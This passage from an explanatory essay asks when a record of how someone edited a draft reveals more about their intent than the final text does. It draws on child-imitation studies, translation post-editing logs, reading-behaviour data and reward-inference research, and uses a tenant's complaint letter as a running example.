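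This fits the single-robot result in Li and colleagues' experiment. When a person can put the robot where they want it, the end state contains most of what a learner needs to know about the position. Timing is also flawed evidence, because it partly reflects what the person thinks of the robot. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent.

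Another approach is to give people more ways to make corrections. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that some wishes can't be expressed through a robot's movement. A person who wants the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop can't show this by moving the arm, because dragging it away from the laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and changes its posture. A learner may then infer the wrong reason for the correction. In their system, the robot's movement stays fixed and the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Only the objects have changed, so one of them must be the reason for the correction.

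In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. When the learners received examples of the arm moving away, none identified the laptop as the reason, and all learned to avoid the place where the two objects had been. When they received examples in which the laptop moved instead, one of the four learners came close to the right answer. The researchers had given it hand-designed descriptions of the arm's position relative to each object. They also produced all the corrections themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would find it natural to give corrections by moving objects. A writing assistant could do something similar for the tenant by accepting a note such as "make this sound more official", which the tenant can write without knowing any law.

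### Can a failed attempt show what someone wanted?

People in Li and colleagues' experiment at least got closer to their goal, but some attempts change nothing. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-old children can still tell what the person was trying to do. Each child watched an adult handle five unfamiliar objects, including a toy dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. One group saw the adult pull it apart. Another group saw the adult try three times in a row, and each time a hand slipped off the end. The adult did not comment or look disappointed. The dumbbell stayed in one piece, which in the terms used for drafts makes this an empty edit.

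Each of the four groups had ten children. Children who had seen the failed attempts performed the intended action in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it completed. The rate was 20% among children who had watched the adult handle the objects in other ways, and 24% among those who had seen no demonstration.

Meltzoff also built a mechanical device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off much as the adult's hands had. He tested 60 children in a separate experiment. Of those who watched a person fail, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. He concluded that children of this age understand people, but not objects, as having goals.

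Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, proposed a simpler explanation. A failed attempt draws attention to the parts of an object that matter and shows roughly how they fit together. A child who sees beads touch the rim of a cup may put them in without thinking about what the adult wanted. To test this, the researchers repeated the study with two new groups. One group saw each object before and after the action, while a screen hid the action itself. The other saw an adult hold the two parts close together once, without trying to join them. (For the dumbbell, the adult simply held it still.)

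| What the children saw | Intended action, first experiment | Intended action, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A successful action | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 44% |
| Only the object before and after | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | Not tested | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 25% | Not tested |

Children who watched failed attempts performed the action less often than in Meltzoff's study, and the new groups performed it about as often without seeing anyone try and fail. Children who had seen a success usually performed the action straight away, while the others more often did something else with the object first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the others may have discovered the action by exploring.

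These results weaken the claim that the children were reading intentions, but they don't refute it. Each group again had only ten children, so the results of 54% and 48% don't rule out a moderate real difference. The children in the before-and-after group had also seen the finished result, so their success is little evidence of how children manage without it. The results from the children who saw the parts held close together are stronger evidence for the simpler explanation. That explanation fits less well with Meltzoff's finding that a machine moving the dumbbell in nearly the same way as a person had much less effect. Huang and colleagues did not test a machine, and they accept that reading intentions may matter in everyday imitation.

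Other studies support parts of both accounts. According to Huang and colleagues, Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) repeated Meltzoff's main result with 18-month-olds, at a rate of 72%, but found that 12-month-olds seldom performed the intended action. In the same study, children who saw only the finished object did worse than those who saw the failed attempts. *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts* (Nielsen, 2009) then obtained the effect at 12 months with new objects whose purpose was easier to see. This suggests that knowing what an object could do helps a child work out what someone is trying to do with it. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* measured how long infants looked at a scene and found that 10- and 12-month-olds recognised failed reaches as directed at a goal. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023)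 found that even 8-month-olds who had watched someone fail to open a box with a toy inside later distinguished between two helpers who opened different boxes.

For a learner, the information in the attempt matters more than the dispute about what children understand. In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, failed attempts more than doubled the rate at which children performed the intended action, compared with unrelated handling, whatever the children understood. But their criticism does suggest that a learner needs to know what the possible goals are, and in Bayes' rule that knowledge belongs in the prior. A slipping hand suggests "pull it apart" only to someone who can imagine the dumbbell in two pieces.

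Infants may even take into account the options a person had. In *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants* (2006), an adult used a particular action to move a toy animal to its destination. Sometimes the adult had to use that action because a barrier blocked the direct way. The infants copied the action more often when there was no barrier and the adult had chosen it freely. A learner that correctly modeled the person's options would make the same distinction, since an action that someone had to take is weak evidence that they liked it.

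Software can also learn goals from attempts that never succeed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trained a system to predict the reward behind a person's behaviour and tested it on simulated robot arms. In tasks where the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, and nothing was picked up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for how close they came to the goal, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward. Every method that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

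The system was trained on situations labelled with their true rewards, an advantage that a company with a file of corrected letters does not have. Where the training set had gaps, the system sometimes inferred a reward that a robot could maximise without doing the task. A robot that tries to do what the person failed to do can go much further astray than one that imitates the person, because it has no example to stay close to if it guesses the goal wrong.

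## When does the editing process tell more than the result?

A learner can use a failed or abandoned attempt only if there is a record of it. Software can replay a complete log of the tenant's edits to reproduce the letter the landlord received, but it can't reconstruct the log from the letter, because many different logs end in the same letter. The log therefore contains at least as much information about intent as the letter does, though not always more.

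### When the end state is enough

Let L be the full log. Since L determines ȳ, its probability splits into two parts, the probability of reaching ȳ and the probability of getting there in this particular way. For two hypotheses about intent, A and B, the likelihood ratio splits in the same way:

P(L | A) / P(L | B) = [P(ȳ | A) / P(ȳ | B)] × [P(L | ȳ, A) / P(L | ȳ, B)]

The end state is a *sufficient statistic* for intent if the last factor is 1 for every log and every pair of hypotheses. Given ȳ, the rest of the log is then equally probable under each intent, so reading it doesn't change how likely each intent is.

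Suppose a tenant corrects two spelling mistakes in a letter, starting with whichever one catches the eye. If contented tenants are as likely as dissatisfied ones to start with a given mistake, the order of the corrections is no evidence of whether this tenant is contented, and we can judge from the corrected letter alone.

The end state is not sufficient in the boiler letter example, where it favoured the contented tenant (A) by 1.5 to 1. Among contented tenants who send this letter, 0.02/0.6, or 3.3%, have rewritten the opening and then restored it. Among tenants who send it but wanted another structure (B), the share is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. The ratio of these shares is 1/15, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 1/10, which is the 10 to 1 in favour of B found earlier. In Li and colleagues' robot experiments, the final path was nearly sufficient when people corrected one robot, but far from sufficient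 when they corrected two.

Reading the log can't make an ideal reader, who knows all these probabilities, less accurate on average, but it can mislead them in a particular case. Two in every hundred contented tenants rewrite the opening out of curiosity, and their logs lead this reader to a confident wrong answer. The same log leads to the right answer more often, because ten times as many dissatisfied tenants produce it.

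Real learners have to estimate the probabilities, and then even the average gain can disappear. The software that scored each push on the grocery bag separately did worse than the software that ignored the pushes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) addresses the related problem of people who have false beliefs or biases such as giving in to temptation. Its method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from a person's movements in a small simulated world. A few observed actions often fit several combinations of the three, so even a correct model of the person may not be enough to identify the preference.

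### What a log reveals about the editor

The largest direct comparison of logs with end states comes from translation. In *Translator2Vec*, Góis and Martins (2019) collected 66,268 sessions in which 332 people corrected machine translations of customer service emails for the company Unbabel. Software converted the keystrokes into a sequence of actions: words inserted, deleted or replaced, jumps forwards and backwards, mouse clicks and selections, and waiting times.

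In one session, an editor corrected "notre système se traduira par", a draft translation of "our system will translate", to "notre système traduit". According to the log, the editor waited 23 seconds, deleted "se", selected "par" with the mouse and deleted it, then went back about seven seconds later to change the verb. Retyping the whole phrase at once would have produced the same text.

Góis and Martins tested how much information these sequences contain by training models to identify which editor had produced a session. They used the seven English–German editors and six English–French editors with the most suitable data. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time for German and 16.7% for French. A model given the draft and the final text was right 30.1% and 35.1% of the time, while a model given the action log was right 84.4% and 67.1% of the time. The action-log model's input included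 only the 50 most frequent words, so it could not rely on an editor's favourite vocabulary.

The editing process evidently contains much information that the two texts don't. But when the researchers removed parts of the log, the results suggested that much of this extra information is about the editor's habits. These figures come from a separate set of sessions, so the full log scores slightly differently.

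| Information given to the model | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Full action log | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| Everything except the edits | 80.6% | 69.4% |
| Edits only | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Mouse clicks and selections only | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| Waiting times only | 53.5% | 44.0% |

Removing every insertion, deletion and replacement lowered the model's score by less than four points, so a model can recognise an editor almost as well without information about what the editor changed. Whether someone selects a word with the mouse or holds down the delete key has little to do with what they want the sentence to say. Recognising the editor also wouldn't help most companies, because they already know who has logged in.

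Knowing someone's habits can still help a learner interpret what they do. Góis and Martins averaged the model's internal description of each editor's recent sessions and used it to predict how long the next document would take. The correlation between predicted and actual time per word, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.18 to 0.48 for French and from 0.24 to 0.39 for German. They also found that editors who waited longer before starting tended to jump back less often, with correlations of about −0.4 and −0.3. A return to an earlier sentence could be a second thought for an editor who reads the whole email and then corrects it from top to bottom, but routine for one who reads and types at the same time.

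### Time, keystrokes and pauses

Effort is evidence of intent because people tend to stop editing when further changes no longer seem worth the effort. If a tenant spends 12 minutes reordering paragraphs, the new order was presumably worth at least 12 minutes to them, unless the job took longer than they expected. If the log records the time, a learner can roughly estimate the minimum a change was worth to the person who made it. Edit distance can provide this estimate only if it closely tracks editing time, and several studies have measured how closely it does.

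*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021) analysed 900 news sentences that nine translators had post-edited. HTER, the edit rate between a draft and its own correction, correlated at 0.70 with the number of keystrokes, 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses longer than a second. It had almost no correlation with the average length of those pauses. A correlation of 0.54 means the edit rate accounts for about 29% of the variation in time.

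Another measure of distance, which counts changed characters instead of words, does better. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, tested it on the English–Spanish segments that Scarton and colleagues' five translators had corrected. Its correlations with keystrokes were 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the translator, but its correlations with time were only 0.55 to 0.73. Distance can therefore stand in well for a record of typing, but it is a poorer guide to how much thought the corrections took.

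The researchers also timed four accounting experts as each corrected 200 answers written by a language model, with the right information beside them. An expert could paste in a long passage within seconds, which adds a lot of edit distance for little work. Edit distance counted in characters correlated with editing time at 0.68. A measure based on text compression, which counts a reused passage as roughly one piece, reached 0.81 when the researchers included the reference text as a source of reused passages.

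In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) recorded how long eight professional editors took to make 17,367 grammar corrections. They tried to predict these times from the sentence lengths and the number and type of edits. The best correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.565, and the predictions were typically off by 16 to 19 seconds, when an average correction took about 30. Sorting the edits into 25 types hardly improved on a few broad categories, which gave a correlation of 0.559. Rewording took the most time, but editors also spent a good part of their time deciding whether a sentence needed correcting at all, which a count of edits doesn't measure.

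In *DivEMT*, 18 translators corrected machine translations of the same English documents into different languages. Google Translate's drafts needed relatively little editing in Arabic, Dutch, Italian and Turkish, but the median speed ranged from 18.6 source words a minute in Italian to 28.7 in Dutch, and the speed gain over translating from scratch ranged from 34% in Turkish to 119% in Dutch. Some of this spread may reflect individual translators, since each language had only three. Four of the 18 thought that post-editing had slowed them down, although the recorded times showed gains for everyone.

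Timing can be especially useful when a person changes nothing. Translators left about a quarter of Google's translated sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, compared with about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. If a tenant sends a 150-word letter unchanged three seconds after it appears, they can't have read it properly, so the lack of edits is no evidence of approval. If they send it after a minute, they may have read it all, but the timing doesn't show whether they liked the letter or noticed the confusing paragraphs and left them in.

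Ahsan and colleagues excluded a tenth translator who had left 68% of the drafts untouched, while none of the others had left more than 25%. In software that stores only final texts, that translator would have looked like the most satisfied of the ten.

Zouhar and colleagues recorded "think time", the delay between opening a segment and making the first edit, separately from the editing that followed. Editors in their study did not clearly spend less total time per word on drafts with higher BLEU scores. An editor needs time to check a good draft as well as a bad one, and a long delay may reflect the difficulty of the original text more than dissatisfaction with the draft.

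### Evidence from reading

People don't edit most chatbot answers; they read them, then ask something else or leave. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way people read an answer reveals how much they like it. In the study, 59 online workers questioned language models about topics from Wikipedia. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose between them. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

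Models that had only the text of the question and answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. It relied heavily on how long the worker spent on each answer and how much of it they read, since people tended to finish the answers they liked.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used the whole dataset to choose the 50 most useful features, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

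Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average rating by 0.12, and training on predictions from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. With gaze data added as well, the gain fell to 0.19, although these predictions had been the most accurate. The researchers suspect that the model had fitted noise in the gaze data.

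Some of the mouse signal also comes from the layout of the page. Long answers did not fit in their box, so workers had to move the mouse over the text to scroll. For short answers, the mouse followed the eyes only loosely, and the model relied more on gaze. Mouse data might be much less useful on a page that displayed every answer in full.

The study recorded workers reading answers they could not edit, so their preference for one of two answers doesn't show what they would have corrected in either. But a similar record could help interpret a corrected draft by showing whether the tenant ever scrolled down to a paragraph they left unchanged.

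### Kinds of process evidence

Different parts of a log can show different things about intent, and a learner would have to rule out an ordinary explanation for each.

| Evidence in the log | What it can show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned attempt: the tenant starts a paragraph about the law and deletes it | A goal the tenant didn't reach | Curiosity, or a change of mind about the goal |
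| Reversal: the tenant changes "disappointed" to "concerned" and back again | A comparison that the original word won | A slip, or a habit of trying things out |
| Order: the tenant corrects the flat number first | The fault that mattered most | Reading from top to bottom |
| Hesitation: the tenant stops for 40 seconds at one sentence | A difficult decision | A ringing phone |
| Stated reason: the tenant writes "too angry" beside a sentence | Which of several explanations for a change is right | Politeness, or a reason invented afterwards |

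Reversals are valuable because they can provide a comparison even when the final text is unchanged. If the tenant tries "concerned" and goes back to "disappointed", the letter ends up identical to the draft, and the preference perceptron learns nothing from it. But the log contains a preference pair in which the draft is preferred to the version with "concerned". The tenant had both versions on the screen, so both were certainly available. Version control misses many such reversals because programmers make them before committing their work.

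A learner shouldn't treat an abandoned attempt in the same way. A letter with half a paragraph about the law is worse than a letter without that paragraph, whatever the tenant wanted. A preference pair that marks the unfinished version as worse would teach a model to avoid legal arguments, even though the tenant may have given up only because they couldn't write one.

Hesitation shows where someone was thinking but not what they concluded. Software can still use it to estimate what a writer is doing. *IRIS* (2026), a system that displays the history of a document, treats a long pause before a burst of typing as planning and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) uses pauses, revisions and cursor movements in a similar way to choose what kind of help to offer. A log can support the conclusion that someone is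 revising without supporting the much stronger conclusion that they want a firmer letter.

Stated reasons are the most specific evidence because they can tell apart explanations that lead to the same edit, such as the tenant's possible reasons for replacing "disappointed". Timing and keystrokes would probably look the same whatever the reason. A short note could show which reason applied, though people don't always know or give their real reasons, and asking for a note after every change would be tiresome.

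### What else leaves a mark in the log

Interruptions are the most obvious confounder. Suppose a learner believes that half of dissatisfied tenants pause for at least ten seconds before sending, but only a tenth of contented ones do. If it starts at even odds, a single pause would raise its estimate that the tenant is dissatisfied to 83%. If phones and children interrupt so many contented tenants that 40% of them actually pause, the correct estimate is 56%.

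Researchers reduce the problem by controlling how people work. *DivEMT* told translators not to leave a sentence open while they did something else, and Ahsan and colleagues displayed a timer to keep translators focused. Nobody can impose such rules on a tenant, so the alternative is to discard long times. Vadehra and colleagues removed corrections that took more than 250 seconds, while *DivEMT* kept any that took less than 45 minutes. The second limit is more than ten times the first, although both studies timed single sentences. A low limit also removes some of the hardest decisions, which may be the ones the person cared about most.

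The editing tool affects what the log records. As Devatine and Abraham point out, the program that recorded the English–Spanish corrections cannot directly move a block of text. An editor who wants a phrase earlier in the sentence has to delete it and enter it again, so a single reordering looks like two changes to the content. A person who dictates or accepts automatic completions will produce a different log from someone who types, even if both want to write the same letter.

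People also edit differently depending on who they think wrote the draft. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra et al., 2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs from people revising computer science abstracts. Humans wrote some of the abstracts and an AI system wrote the others, and only some participants were told which kind they had. The researchers divided each log into bursts of editing and classified each burst as adding, cutting, substituting or restructuring.

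Among editors with at least a master's degree, disclosing that an abstract came from AI lowered the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. Disclosing that an abstract came from a human raised restructuring by 11 points and lowered substitution by 18. A learner that treated a lack of restructuring as satisfaction with the structure would infer that these editors liked an AI abstract's organisation better once they knew its source. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI text that makes editors unwilling to put effort into deeper changes.

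Exploration is harder to rule out than an interruption because it can produce the same text as a serious attempt. A tenant who wonders how a formal opening would look may type one and then delete it. It might help to know how long the text stayed on the screen, or whether the tenant tried the same opening in later letters, but neither would conclusively distinguish exploration from a serious attempt.

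### Privacy and storage

Deleted text is text that someone decided not to share. A log of the boiler letter might include a sentence about the landlord's character that the tenant typed in anger and removed before sending. The deleted passages most informative to a learner can be the ones the writer would least like a company to keep. People who know the software saves deleted text may write their first drafts elsewhere, and then the log loses its advantage over the final text.

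Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous. Góis and Martins replaced the editors' names and the 50 remaining words with numbers before they published their data, but their own model can identify an editor from the rest of the log. The model had only six or seven candidates and at least 641 earlier sessions from each, so picking one person out of thousands would be much harder. Chang and colleagues stored no video and removed their workers' identifiers, but they warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent.

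Storage is a smaller obstacle for text. Da Silva and colleagues' logs contain 236,033 edits, or about 272 per session. At roughly 20 bytes per edit, a session takes up about 5 kilobytes, a few times the size of the abstract. Saving a full copy of a 1,500-character abstract after every edit would take about 400 kilobytes. Mouse and gaze records grow faster. Chang and colleagues' workers spent at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so sampling ten times a second would produce at least 900 mouse positions and 900 gaze positions per conversation.

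A logger can also save selectively. The one in *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) stores everything the writer has typed whenever they press backspace, so it keeps the wording they delete. To avoid storing many nearly identical copies, it starts a new entry only after the writer has gone three seconds without pressing the key. This keeps most abandoned sentences but leaves out the rhythm of individual keystrokes, which is useful for identifying people but is weak evidence of what they want.

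### Reconstructing a missing log

Most files of corrected outputs have no log, so a learner has to consider what edits might have been made. Shah and colleagues' algorithm does the same kind of reasoning for the room with the vase. It starts with a guess about what Alice values and considers every sequence of actions that could have produced the room as the robot finds it. It weights each sequence by its probability under the current guess, shifts the guess towards values that would make those sequences more likely, and repeats.

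An algorithm can infer a person's goals, as well as things to avoid, from how their actions changed the environment. In one simulated world, a robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. The robot has no instructions about apples, but the algorithm infers that she wanted them picked, so the robot keeps picking apples.

The algorithm's inference depends on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them, so the inference stays uncertain. If it assumes 100 steps, it infers that she can't care much about apples, since she could have collected far more than two. The longer it assumes she has been walking around an unbroken vase, the stronger the evidence that she wants it intact. For the tenant's letter, a learner that assumed an hour of editing would wrongly infer that the paragraph order was fine. Recording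 one number, the total editing time, could prevent this mistake even if the software keeps nothing else.

The assumed starting point matters too. When the algorithm was given Alice's actual starting point, the robot broke the vase far from her route. When the algorithm treated every starting point as possible, the robot avoided the vase, because on some of the possible routes Alice would have had to walk around it. The algorithm inferred that she had taken care to avoid the vase, which she had never needed to do, so the robot's behavior was right only by luck. With a machine's draft, the starting point is usually recorded, so a learner has no reason to rely on this kind of luck.

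Some wishes still can't be told apart. In another of the simulated worlds, a toy train needs batteries, and the robot finds that one battery is missing and the train is running. The algorithm infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries, since either wish would explain the missing one. A stated reason would have settled this, but a log of her movements probably would not, because both wishes lead her to put the battery in the train.

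Considering every possible past works only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples possible pasts instead. The method trains one model to predict which action came last and another to predict the state of the world before it, so the software can step backwards from the end state. It then simulates forwards from there, using its current estimate of what the person values, and compares the two histories. If it currently estimates that the person wants to break a vase, the vase breaks in the forward simulation but is whole in the backward one, so the method lowers the value it assigns to breaking vases. In some cases, the method learned how to make a simulated cheetah balance on its front leg from a single snapshot of it doing so. The snapshot included each joint's speed as well as its position, so it held some information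 about the movement that had led to it.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room. It would be hard to infer from the mess how tidy he would like the room to be.

The tenant's boiler letter has the same problem, and better simulation can't remove it. Using the invented figures, a perfect simulator would infer that 22% of tenants who send this letter have rewritten and restored the opening. The probability that the tenant was content is 9% in those cases and 74% in the others. The weighted average is 60%, the same figure Bayes' rule gave for the end state alone.
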